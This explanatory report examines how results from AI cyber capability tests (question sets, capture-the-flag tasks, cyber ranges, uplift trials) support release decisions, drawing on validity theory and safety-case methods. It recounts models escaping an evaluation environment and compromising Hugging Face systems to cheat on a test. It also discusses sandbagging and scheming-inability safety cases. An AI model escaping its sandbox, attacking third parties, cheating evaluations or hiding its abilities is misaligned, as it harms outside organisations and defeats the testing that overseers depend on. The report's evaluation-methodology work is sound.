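# Establishing the external validity of AI cyber capability tests used in release decisions

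## What cyber tests are asked to show before a model is released

A cyber capability test measures how well an AI model can carry out a cyberattack by finding weaknesses in computer systems, breaking in, and reaching something of value inside. Developers of the most advanced models and some government institutes run these tests before release, and the results help determine who gets the model and with what restrictions. The tests take place in closed environments, on machines that no business depends on, but the decisions affect hospitals, banks and companies that the testers have never seen. Release decisions therefore depend heavily on external validity, the degree to which a result holds for targets, attackers, settings and times other than those in the test.

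### How a test result comes to bear on a release

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a document in which the company names the risks it considers severe and commits to act when a model reaches a certain level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the industry body's members do this. A company first works out how attackers could do serious damage with a model. It then defines a capability threshold, an ability that would make the damage feasible, and tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the company adds safeguards, such as refusals and closer monitoring of use, or restricts the release.

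A threshold could be based on something other than capability. The computing power used in training is easy to count, but more of it does not always mean more danger. A threshold based on risk itself, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm, would be the most direct, but nobody can reliably estimate either in advance. Some developers describe a damaging outcome and assess how much closer the model brings an attacker to it. Capability became the usual choice because it tracks danger better than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk. Someone still has to infer risk from capability, however, and the Frontier Model Forum lists that step among its open questions.

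The thresholds its members had in force in January 2026 differ a good deal. Several refer to uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it.

| Developer | What the threshold describes |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Uplift that lets a moderately skilled person find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
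| Google DeepMind | Uplift in high-impact attacks, enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta (first of three) | Automated takeover of a company-sized network with best-practice protection |
| Microsoft ("high" level) | Meaningful uplift for a low-to-medium-skilled attacker in highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Removal of bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |

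These thresholds require different evidence. A model that takes over an unprotected test network has not met Meta's threshold, because Meta specifies a protected one. Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds refer to a particular kind of person, so the natural test compares how such people perform with and without the model. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which no test in a closed environment can show. As the Forum concedes, nobody has defined how large a "meaningful" uplift is or settled which protections count as best practice.

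European law supports a similar arrangement. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Under Measures 4.1 and 4.2, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and reassess before going ahead, and where necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. Signing is voluntary. Developers may also prove compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission begins enforcement.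 The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

All these schemes require a judgement before the public has the model. If a developer waited for recorded harm, people would already have been hurt, and if it had published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody could recall the copies. Past attacks such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya in 2017 give an idea of how bad a cyberattack can get, but not of what a new model would add. Developers therefore have to rely on test results in place of evidence of actual harm.

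### What an attack involves, and how the tests imitate it

An intrusion into a company typically has four stages. The attacker gains entry, establishes a foothold (a lasting position on one machine), moves to other machines, and carries out the objective, such as copying data or shutting systems down. Failure at any stage can end the attack, so skill at only one stage may not be enough to complete it.

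Companies put defences at every stage of an attack. The European Commission's code, which requires signatories to protect their own unreleased models from theft, lists several: login checks that need more than a password, regular software updates, filtering of suspicious email, endpoint protection (software on each machine that detects or blocks malicious activity) and a security team that follows up the alerts. Updates and login checks work whether or not anyone is watching. A security operations centre, the staff who watch a network for intrusions and respond to them, can stop an attack that is already succeeding, provided that the attacker is slow or conspicuous enough to be noticed.

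The simplest tests are question sets. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open-ended ones, which often need a written marking guide because many answers could be right. Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, but they test what a model knows about security rather than whether it can act on that knowledge.

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security exercise in which the model has to act to recover a hidden string. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The Frontier Model Forum points to several weaknesses in these tasks. The model receives an explicit goal, while a real attacker faces much more ambiguity. The training data may have included solutions to public exercises. Developers also use different harnesses, which makes their scores hard to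 compare.

Some tasks use flaws that once existed in real programs instead of invented puzzles. Developers cite two collections of such tasks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, in their release documents. The software is realistic, but the situation is still artificial in one respect, because someone has already found the flaw and the tester knows it is there. An attacker looking at an unfamiliar company can't be sure there is a flaw to find.

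Cyber ranges come closest to reproducing a whole attack. A range is a simulated network in which a multi-step attack can be run and recorded. Builders can segment the network, mix different types of machine and add security controls. The model must link the stages of the attack by itself. According to the Forum, ranges have the same harness problem as capture-the-flag tasks, and they may not reflect real conditions because no defenders are present.

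More realistic tests cover fewer cases. A question set can hold thousands of items, while a testing team may have only a handful of ranges, each simulating one invented company. Testing a model on one realistic network provides little evidence of how much networks vary, which a developer also needs to know to generalise from the result.

Two other methods involve people. In red-team exercises, security experts probe the model with whatever requests they think will be revealing. In controlled trials, some participants work with the model and others with ordinary resources such as a search engine, and the difference between the groups' results measures uplift directly.

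### The vocabulary of validity, in one example

Suppose that a model attacks a range built to resemble a medium-sized company, and takes over the whole network in six of ten attempts.

Internal validity concerns whether six successes in ten attempts is a sound result for this range. It would not be if the scoring program had counted a partial takeover as a full one, or if the model's training data had included a description of the range. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and another ten might give three successes or eight.

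External validity concerns whether the six successes, assuming they are sound, predict what would happen under other conditions, such as a company with a different layout, a network with a security team, an attacker with a larger budget, or next year's software. The result could be valid inside the range and still be a poor predictor for any of these.

The construct is the ability that the test is meant to measure but cannot observe directly, here the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Testers see only the takeovers and infer the ability from them. Keller, Steed and Bergman warn that this kind of inference often fails in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US standards agency NIST. In their example, a benchmark records accuracy on a set of maths problems, and people then report it as "mathematical reasoning". Calling six takeovers of one range "the ability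 to attack companies" would be the same kind of inference.

A criterion is an outcome outside the test against which someone can check the scores. Recorded intrusions are the obvious criterion for cyber tests. If models with high scores on a cyber range later turned up in more successful intrusions, allowing for how widely people used them, that would be evidence that the range's scores are valid. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, describes criterion validity as agreement with a known, validated standard, and gives the example of whether success on olympiad mathematics predicts scores on other reasoning benchmarks. The choice of criterion matters because scores on two cyber ranges could agree perfectly in that sense and still be poor predictors of how models would perform against real companies.

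### Capability, use and harm

The six takeovers are evidence of capability, meaning what the model can do when someone gets its best performance. Use covers whether attackers adopt the model and how much it adds to what they already had. Harm is what happens to victims, such as stolen records, lost money or a hospital without its computers. Few criminals may take up a dangerous capability, and even constant use of a model may make no difference to the damage if criminals use it only for routine chores.

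*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes an attacker's progress toward a given harm as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that attacker. Each attacker already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, infrastructure or access, and the model may supply others. In the paper's running example, an extortion gang that already knows how to collect ransoms might lack only the skill to move through a network, and the model would supply that last rung. A novice using the same model, with the same range score, might take over the network but have no idea how to profit from it.

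A model can compromise real systems without an attacker using it. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the test. No criminal had directed them. This is good evidence that the models' ability extended to at least one real company, but it doesn't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many other companies would have withstood the attack.

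### False alarm and false reassurance

A test can mislead a developer by overstating or understating a model's danger. A false alarm could occur if the model's six takeovers all succeeded only because the test had no security team to cut them off within the hour. The developer would then restrict a model that would have done little damage. Some of the loss would fall on defenders, who use the same skills to find and repair flaws. CSIS notes that AI systems in one US government competition found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches.

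A test gives false reassurance when it understates the danger. The harness may have been poor, or the token budget (the limit on how much text a model may read and produce in one attempt) may have run out while the model was still making progress. The model may also have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Attackers with more patience and better tools would then discover after release the capabilities that testers missed. This error is usually harder to undo than an unnecessary restriction, because a developer can lift a restriction later but cannot reverse an intrusion.

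The same test can inflate a model's score by leaving out defenders and lower it by setting a tight token budget, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. Leaving out defenders also makes failure more informative than success about how the model would do against a defended network. If a model fails to take over an undefended network despite a serious effort to get its best performance, it would very probably fail against the same network with defenders. Success doesn't establish whether it could take over the defended network.

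### What the EU code and NIST's guidance require

Appendix 3.1 of the European Commission's code commits signatories to model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (others can obtain consistent results with the same materials and conditions). Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research organisation RAND, had already proposed all three, along with a fourth, portability, which is not in the code. The obligation applies to the full assessment required before a release, but not to the lighter tests that signatories may run at other times.

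The glossary defines internal validity as results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. For external validity, evaluations must be "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy for model behaviour" beyond the test environment. External validity concerns only the model's behaviour. The probability and severity of any resulting harm fall under a separate duty, Measure 3.4.

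The suggested evidence for external validity is also thin. It consists of three examples: documenting the environment, how it diverges from the real world, and how diverse it is. The list for internal validity has eleven, including adequate sample sizes, repeated runs and keeping test material out of training data. A developer who writes "our range had no security team" has documented a divergence, but has not shown how far the number of takeovers would fall from six with a security team present, which is the figure needed for a release decision.

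Appendix 3.2 goes further by requiring testers to at least match the skill of the relevant attackers in getting performance out of the model, which guards against a weak harness. Measure 4.1 also adds a safety margin, and signatories must consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things, when they set it. A developer can know that accuracy only by comparing earlier test results with what happened afterwards. The margin protects against false reassurance but, if anything, makes false alarms more frequent.

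In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents its contents as voluntary and preliminary, and states that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes external validity as one of four design principles in the draft, alongside comparability, cost control and performance optimisation. On that description, external validity is an aim to weigh against expense, whereas the EU code makes it a commitment. The draft also recommends that evaluators define their objectives at the start and qualify their claims at the end.

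The Princeton researchers want NIST to add reliability to those principles. They tested 14 leading models, running each task five times, and found that the same agent often succeeds on one run and fails on the next under identical conditions. This inconsistency is a defect for a business that wants to automate its work, but how much it hinders an attacker depends on the target. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, while on a well-watched network the first failure may alert the defenders. An average success rate of six in ten does not distinguish between these situations.

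NIST AI 800-3, a companion report, uses data from 22 models on three general benchmarks to show how evaluators can state the uncertainty of a score more precisely. This precision applies only to performance on the benchmark. Keller and colleagues still consider it an open research question how well tests before release predict a model's risks and impacts afterwards.

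## Stating the claim and the steps from score to harm

The claim "the model can hack companies" is almost impossible to refute. If the model fails against one company, a defender of the claim can reply that it would have hacked another, or that it would have succeeded with a better harness. If it succeeds, nobody can tell whether the claim was about that kind of company. For a test result to count for or against a claim, the evaluator has to specify the kind of company and the harness before the test.

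### What the claim has to specify

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes any evaluation by five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The same fields can describe a claim about cyberattacks, with the attacker listed under conditions.

The object being tested is the model together with its harness, because both affect the score. The product that customers receive may differ from it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model before adding any safeguards, again after adding them, and once more close to release. A model that takes over a cyber range before safeguards are added may refuse to attempt the task in the test close to release.

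The population is a rule for which targets count. "Companies" is a poor rule because it covers both a bakery with one laptop and a bank with thousands of machines. "Office networks of 20 to 200 machines that install updates within a month" is better because two people could agree on whether a given network fits.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) offers definitions of attackers that an evaluator can borrow. Its "technical non-expert" has some technical training but little or no knowledge of security, up to $1,000 to spend and several weeks to work. A "cybersecurity apprentice" has the same money and time but one to three years of professional experience. At the top of the scale, a well-resourced state may spend $10 million to $1 billion on a single operation lasting years. A claim of uplift also has to state what the same attacker achieves without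 the model.

The outcome should be something an observer could record, such as control of every machine on the network. "Hacking" is too vague because it covers both copying one file and shutting down a hospital. The period matters because a result from March may not hold in September, after companies have fixed their software and harnesses have improved. Without an end date, a claim that something will happen can't be shown false, because it could still happen later.

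### Kane's four inferences

Even a precise claim about real companies goes well beyond a score on a cyber range. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, devised a method for examining the reasoning from a score to such a claim. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) asks evaluators to write down every step from the score to the conclusion and the assumption behind each step, then collect evidence on the assumptions that look most doubtful.

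Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that the test measures the algebra that calculus requires. It also assumes, usually without noticing, that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra and that students who pass the test would gain little from taking it. If the remedial course is useless, even a perfect algebra test produces bad placements. Kane thought that such unnoticed assumptions cause more trouble than errors of logic. Release decisions rest on them too. Restricting a dangerous model, for example, helps only if the restriction keeps attackers away from it.

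In this approach, the evaluator validates a particular interpretation or use of a score, not the test itself. Kane adds in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that more ambitious claims need more support, and that validating an interpretation does not validate a decision based on it. Good evidence that a model can take control of six in ten cyber ranges would not by itself show that the developer should withhold the model.

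Kane usually divides the reasoning into four inferences. Applied to the model that took over a range in six of ten attempts, they look like this:

| Inference | Assumption | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from what the model did to a score of six in ten | The scoring program counts full takeovers and nothing else | The logs show that two of the six were partial |
| Generalisation: from the score to the expected score on similar tasks | The attempts and the range are a fair sample of those tasks | On a second range of the same design, the model succeeds once in ten attempts |
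| Extrapolation: from the expected score to performance against real companies | The things that decide success in the range also decide it outside | The range's builders planted flaws that real companies have repaired |
| Decision: from performance in the world to restricting the model | The restriction prevents more harm than it causes | Attackers already have another model that is just as capable |

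*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for generalisation. The test material must be independent of the model, which rules out training on it. The cases must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. Ten attempts on one cyber range sample the model's behaviour ten times but the population of networks only once. If six of the ten succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on that range is about 26% to 88%.

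Extrapolation is usually harder. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine it through ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to measure progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt the collection by the same procedure, leading models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Results from cyber ranges might follow a similar pattern, though the ImageNet findings don't prove it. If they do, a range could support the claim that a new model is more capable than its predecessor without showing what share of companies either could break into. Most developers' thresholds describe an absolute level of ability, so a ranking would not show whether a model had reached one.

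Kane's four usual inferences are optional. *The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) quotes his remark that they are "examples and not … a checklist", and uses six inferences to justify an assessment of trainee exercise physiologists. It also uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout, in which each step has a warrant (the reason for making it), backing (evidence for the warrant) and a rebuttal, and the conclusion of one step becomes the starting fact for the next. A cyber argument needs at least two steps that Kane's four leave out, one from capability to use and one from use to harm.

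### When two sound studies do not make an argument

Different organizations usually supply the evidence for different steps. A developer runs the cyber range, a security firm studies defenders, and a government agency counts incidents. Kane's warning that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link applies here, but Reynolds points out that someone must first check that the links connect. Two inferences may each be well supported and still not support the conclusion drawn from them together.

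Suppose a range study finds that a model takes over undefended networks 60% of the time, and a separate study finds that security teams stop 80% of intrusions. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.2 gives the model's takeover rate on defended networks, 12%, only if both studies cover the same kind of network and security teams stop this model's intrusions as often as they stopped those in the second study. If the model is harder to detect than the attackers in that study and the teams stop only half of its intrusions, the rate rises to 30%. If it is easier to detect and they stop 95%, the rate drops to 3%.

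Reynolds states the condition formally. Let B be the system's test result, D an intermediate outcome (here, an intrusion that would succeed if nobody intervened) and Z the final outcome. The calculation requires P(Z | D, B), the probability of the final outcome given both the intermediate outcome and the test result. The second study supplies only P(Z | D), an average over the attackers it included. An evaluator can use P(Z | D) instead if the test result provides no further information about Z once D is known. This is doubtful for cyberattacks, because the skill that helps a model complete a cyber range may also help it avoid notice.

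Vendors of AI legal research tools left a step out of their argument. As Reynolds recounts, they advertised the tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the tools retrieved their material from authoritative databases. The vendors had published no evidence on whether the answers were true, and a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

### More distance, more evidence

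Few evaluators can investigate every step in equal depth. *Measurement to Meaning*, by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, helps them set priorities by requiring more evidence the wider the conceptual gap between what the evaluator measured and what the claim is about. To judge the gap, an evaluator asks whether the claim concerns an observable criterion or a construct, and whether they measured that same thing. If they measured something else, the argument may go directly from what they measured to what the claim is about, or it may pass through a construct.

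The paper's example is a system that solves olympiad mathematics problems. Claiming that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a short step, because both draw on similar techniques. Claiming that it reasons like a human expert is a much longer step, because human reasoning also includes common sense and the ability to adapt.

Range scores support a similar series of claims. One is that a model would do equally well in further attempts on the same range. The evaluator measured this kind of performance directly, so the main questions are whether the attempts were typical and whether conditions stay the same. A claim about intrusions into real companies concerns a different criterion, so the evaluator needs evidence that range scores predict such intrusions. The claim that the model has "the ability to carry out cyberattacks" concerns a construct. To support it, scores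 should agree with other measures of attack ability and not simply track something else, such as general programming skill.

An evaluator who cannot support the broadest claim can therefore keep the score and make a narrower claim. If range scores reliably predicted real intrusions, developers could use them to make such predictions while still disagreeing about the construct, cyber ability. The framework differs here from the psychologist Samuel Messick's theory, which treats every kind of validity evidence as bearing on the construct.

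The framework is more useful for ordering claims than for deciding when the evidence is sufficient. The gap has no unit, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe the ratings in their worked example as subjective. Two competent evaluators could agree that real companies differ more from the tested range than a second range would, and still disagree about whether results from ten realistic ranges are enough to support a claim about real companies.

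### The safety case for inability

A developer preparing a release often wants to support the claim that the model cannot do serious damage. Nuclear, aviation and rail companies defend comparable claims with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, adapted the idea to cyberattacks. They used an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. They chose it because it is the simplest case to make and because developers were already relying on it without spelling it out.

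The argument starts from the objective that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and replaces it, step by step, with claims that a test can check.

1. The developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the template's example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. "Uplift" here means raising that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher.
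2. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks, which are tasks that testers can run and whose results should indicate the dangerous ability. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each set has a pass mark based on how people at the different levels perform without the model.
3. The developer chooses evaluation settings. The model may work alone, work with occasional help from an expert, or assist human participants in a controlled trial.
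4. The results should show that nobody at the lower level, using the model, reaches the higher level's pass mark.

Each replacement depends on a side-claim, which the template shows next to the main argument. For example, replacing infrastructure with capture-the-flag tasks requires evidence that a model that fails the tasks would be little help in attacking the infrastructure. The template also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One is that a developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly on.

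Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for some side-claims. They assume that they have identified every relevant feature of the proxy tasks and every important reason why testing might miss an ability. They describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the main difficulty for such arguments. For attacks unlike any seen before, they propose monitoring the model after release and withdrawing it if necessary, though a developer could not withdraw a model whose weights were public.

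The choice of risk models is also open to question. The template recommends testing at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities, on the reasoning that an AI model that fails there is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This holds if abilities come in a fixed order, but a model might be useless to a beginner who cannot follow its suggestions and still save an expert weeks of work. The Frontier Model Forum observes that its members' thresholds mostly concern less skilled attackers and generally leave out the most capable groups, which could do the greatest harm.

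The template dates from 2024 and treats autonomous AI attacks as speculative. After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, a developer using the template would have to add risk models with no human attacker.

### Why "cannot" needs more than "can"

The claim that a model can take over a given range means that at least one way of running the model works, so one genuine success proves it, however many other attempts failed. Proving that the model cannot do so would mean ruling out every harness, prompt and budget that an attacker might try, and testers can never try them all. A failed attempt may therefore reflect weak testing or bad luck rather than a lack of ability. For example, a model that succeeds one time in ten will still fail ten times in a row about a third of the time.

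Social scientists met the same problem in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Freiesleben and Zezulka use as a case study. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of teenagers from more than 4,200 families had turned out. All the models did poorly, and the best score for predicting material hardship was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Some researchers asked whether life outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that concluding this would require showing that the models were varied enough, that there was enough data, and that the survey had recorded the facts that matter. Otherwise, the poor predictions might be due to the models or the data.

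A developer who infers from a model's failure on cyber tests that it lacks a dangerous ability has a similar burden. The testers must have tried sufficiently varied harnesses, allowed enough time and tokens, and given the model the tools that a real attacker would have. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts and harness, and to train the model further on worked examples, until more effort brings little gain. Even then, a state may hold a private collection of software flaws that the testers can't match. To allow for this, the template sets the pass mark conservatively, so that a model that performs somewhat better in an attacker's hands would still fall short of a dangerous ability.

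The testers' own expectations can also weaken the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist for cyber inability arguments, which warns about evaluations whose designers already assumed that AI lacks the ability being tested. For example, testers who expect a model to stall at the first stage of an attack might allow only enough tokens for that stage, then report that the model never reached the second. The checklist advises developers to look actively for evidence against their own claim.

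Outside reviewers took that approach with Google DeepMind's safety case that a model lacked the awareness of its own situation and the stealth needed for scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents three counter-cases, the first directed at the use of test results. The reviewers objected that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, that the tests of awareness were narrow, and that the tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, they argued that observing a system's behaviour without knowing how it works inside is not enough to justify a high-stakes deployment. The objection applies equally to claims of cyber inability, which also infer that an ability is absent from behaviour on particular tasks.

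A success does not show how often the model would succeed, or whether a less skilled operator could get the same result.

### Rewriting "the model can hack companies"

The six takeovers in ten attempts could support a claim such as this, with invented details:

> Version 4 of the model, running in harness H, takes control of every machine in range R in at least a quarter of attempts. Each attempt gets 50 million tokens and no human help after the start. Range R has 40 machines, several known flaws, no endpoint protection and no security team. The claim covers the six months after the test if the model, harness and range stay the same.

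The attacker in this claim is anyone who can obtain the model and harness, pay for the tokens and start the run. "At least a quarter" comes from the lower end of the 26% to 88% interval. The claim could turn out to be wrong: if forty further attempts produced only four takeovers, the evaluator would have good reason to drop it. To get from there to "the model can hack companies", and on to a decision, someone would still have to support these inferences:

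1. Other ranges of the same design would fall about as often as range R.
2. Real office networks would fall too, although nobody has guaranteed that they contain a flaw the model can find.
3. Endpoint protection and a security team would not stop most of the attacks.
4. The released product would do what version 4 did, or attackers would get round its safeguards.
5. Attackers would choose to use the model, and could build or obtain a harness as good as H.
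6. Their use of it would cause damage beyond what they already cause without it.
7. The result would still hold after the six months, with newer software on both sides.
8. Restricting the model would prevent more harm than it causes.

How many of these a developer needs depends on the threshold. The first three would cover most of what Meta's first threshold requires, while Google DeepMind's threshold also requires evidence about attackers' use of the model and the resulting damage.

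## Checking that the test measures attack ability

The claim about range R only counts takeovers, but most developers' thresholds describe abilities. To compare the six takeovers with a threshold, an evaluator needs a reason to think they measure attack ability. The model may have succeeded because the range's builders left a hint behind, or it may have only the part of the ability that this range requires. Psychologists and educational testers have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and researchers who study AI benchmarks now borrow much of their theory.

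### One kind of validity instead of three

To validate a test, early testers compared its scores with something they already trusted. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* cites a 1937 definition of validity as the correlation between a test and another objective measure of the same thing. Many psychological traits had no such measure, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out construct validity for those cases.

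Testers then distinguished three kinds of validity: content validity (whether the tasks cover the subject), criterion validity and construct validity. They could treat the three as substitutes and report whichever they had. Messick thought this fragmented the evidence. In *Validity* (1987; published as a handbook chapter in 1989), he argued that construct validity is the only kind and that it needs several lines of evidence. In a 1995 article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores.

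Messick, like Kane, holds that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test, because the score also depends on who takes the test and in what setting. He calls validation a continuing process because the evidence can go out of date. For example, a later model may solve the range by a route the range's builders never considered.

He wrote mainly about people, but he used "score" to mean any summary of consistent performance, including performance in realistic simulations, and he allowed that objects and institutions could be scored too. Applying the theory to software therefore extends it only a little.

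### Tests that are too narrow or too broad

Messick described two faults and thought every assessment had some of both. Construct underrepresentation means that the test omits important parts of the ability. A cyber range without a security team doesn't test whether a model can avoid detection, and one without employees doesn't test whether it can deceive them. Leaving out the security team raises scores, but leaving out employees can lower them, because a model that is good at deception can't use that skill.

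Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability being tested. It can make a test too hard, as when a science exam contains so much dense text that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. It can also make a test too easy, through stray clues or familiar material (for an AI model, that includes cheating and prior exposure to the test). Messick warns that "authentic" simulations are prone to this problem because contextual clues make a complicated situation manageable. In a purpose-built range of 40 machines, every machine may be there for a reason, while a real company also has old printers and forgotten servers that lead nowhere. A model that follows every lead would do well in the range but waste most of its time in the company.

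Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick notes that a science exam full of dense text may predict performance well in a job that requires reading as well as science. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model on 50 security challenges, and it often failed through simple mistakes in the commands it typed. Those mistakes are part of the ability if the claim is about a model working alone, but they are mostly noise if the claim is about uplift, since a person with a little experience would correct the command and carry on. Testers who want to make both claims have to record why each attempt failed.

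### Six kinds of evidence

Messick divides the evidence for construct validity into six aspects. He offers them partly as a check on arguments of Kane's type, which can be incomplete or aimed at the wrong target even when every listed assumption has support. An evaluator may leave an aspect out, but has to defend the omission. Applied to a cyber range, the six look like this:

| Aspect | Question | Evidence to collect | Sign of failure |
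|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the parts of an attack that matter? | A map of the range's steps against real attacks, checked by people who investigate intrusions | Nearly all the points come from one stage |
| Substantive | Does the model succeed through the reasoning that the steps should require? | Logs of commands and reasoning, compared with those of human experts | The model tries everything until something works |
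| Structural | Does the scoring reflect how the steps of an attack combine? | Estimates of each step's difficulty, and scores under several weightings | Models change places when the weights change |
| Generalizability | Would other ranges, runs and scorers give a similar result? | Repeated runs, several ranges, and a second team scoring the same logs | Six takeovers on one range, one on its twin |
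| External | Do scores agree with other measures of attack ability, and less with measures of other things? | The same models' results on other cyber tests and on general programming tests | The range ranks models exactly as a programming test does |
| Consequential | Does acting on the score cause harm that a better test would have avoided? | A record of what followed each restriction or release, traced to its cause | A developer restricts a harmless model because the range contained a hint |

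### Choosing tasks from recorded misuse

For the content aspect, Messick requires tasks to be representative as well as relevant, with each part of the domain sampled according to its importance. Importance can mean what practitioners do most often or what separates experts from beginners. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a framework that accounts for both.

The framework bases its account of what attackers do on an analysis of more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, along with detailed reconstructions of real breaches and a public database of major incidents. It covers seven types of attack, or "archetypes", chosen because they were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: deceptive messages, malicious software, flooding a service until it fails, intercepting traffic between two parties, reaching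 a database through a website, attacking a website's visitors, and exploiting flaws that the software's maker does not know about. It follows each archetype through seven stages, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to the final objective.

To find out what attackers find difficult, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, assuming that a Google specialist of median skill did the work without AI. Any stage that made up at least 10% of the cost counted as a bottleneck. Preparing the tools for the attack made up about 36% on average and reconnaissance about 19%. Exploiting the flaw, which gets much of the attention in AI testing, made up just under 10%.

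The researchers then picked 50 challenges from the private library of a testing company, Pattern Labs. The challenges were unpublished, so they were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. That model is long out of date, but its uneven results still matter for test design. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks about staying undetected and 6.25% of attempts at exploiting flaws, so a test of exploitation alone would have missed its strongest area. The researchers suspect that the tasks about staying undetected were easier partly because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands, in which case the format of the tasks explains some of the gap.

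Sampling from past misuse shows which kinds of help attackers want, including dull ones that a test designer might never think of, such as looking up a target's staff. But the sample contains only what Google could see. One of the main sources was activity on Gemini by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries, which would exclude criminals who have not been identified or who run an open model on a private machine. The 12,000 records are also of attempts, with no indication of how many succeeded.

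Records of attackers' requests have a more serious gap, because people ask a model for things they expect it to manage. Records from the years when models could write short scripts contain many requests for short scripts and few or none for a complete intrusion. The escape that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 involved no attacker, so no collection of attackers' requests would have suggested testing for it. Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating their set of attacks, which helps with new kinds of misuse once someone has recorded them. Tasks that test abilities nobody has yet misused have to come from theory. A designer could consider, for each stage of an attack, what a tireless attacker working on a thousand targets at once would do differently.

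Two later steps in the framework also weaken its coverage. The challenges came from an existing library, so they were limited to what the vendor had already built. The framework is meant to measure how much AI lowers the cost of an attack, but the published results are mainly the shares of challenges solved. The researchers use their own judgement to infer lower attack costs from solved challenges.

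### Reasoning, weights and repeat scoring

A takeover by itself shows little about how the model achieved it. To study the process behind an answer, Messick suggests having people think aloud while they work and comparing the methods of novices and experts. The logs that a range records automatically provide similar evidence. The evaluator can write down in advance what each step should require, then check whether the logs show it. For example, a step might require the model to work out from the files on one machine which other machine holds the customer records.

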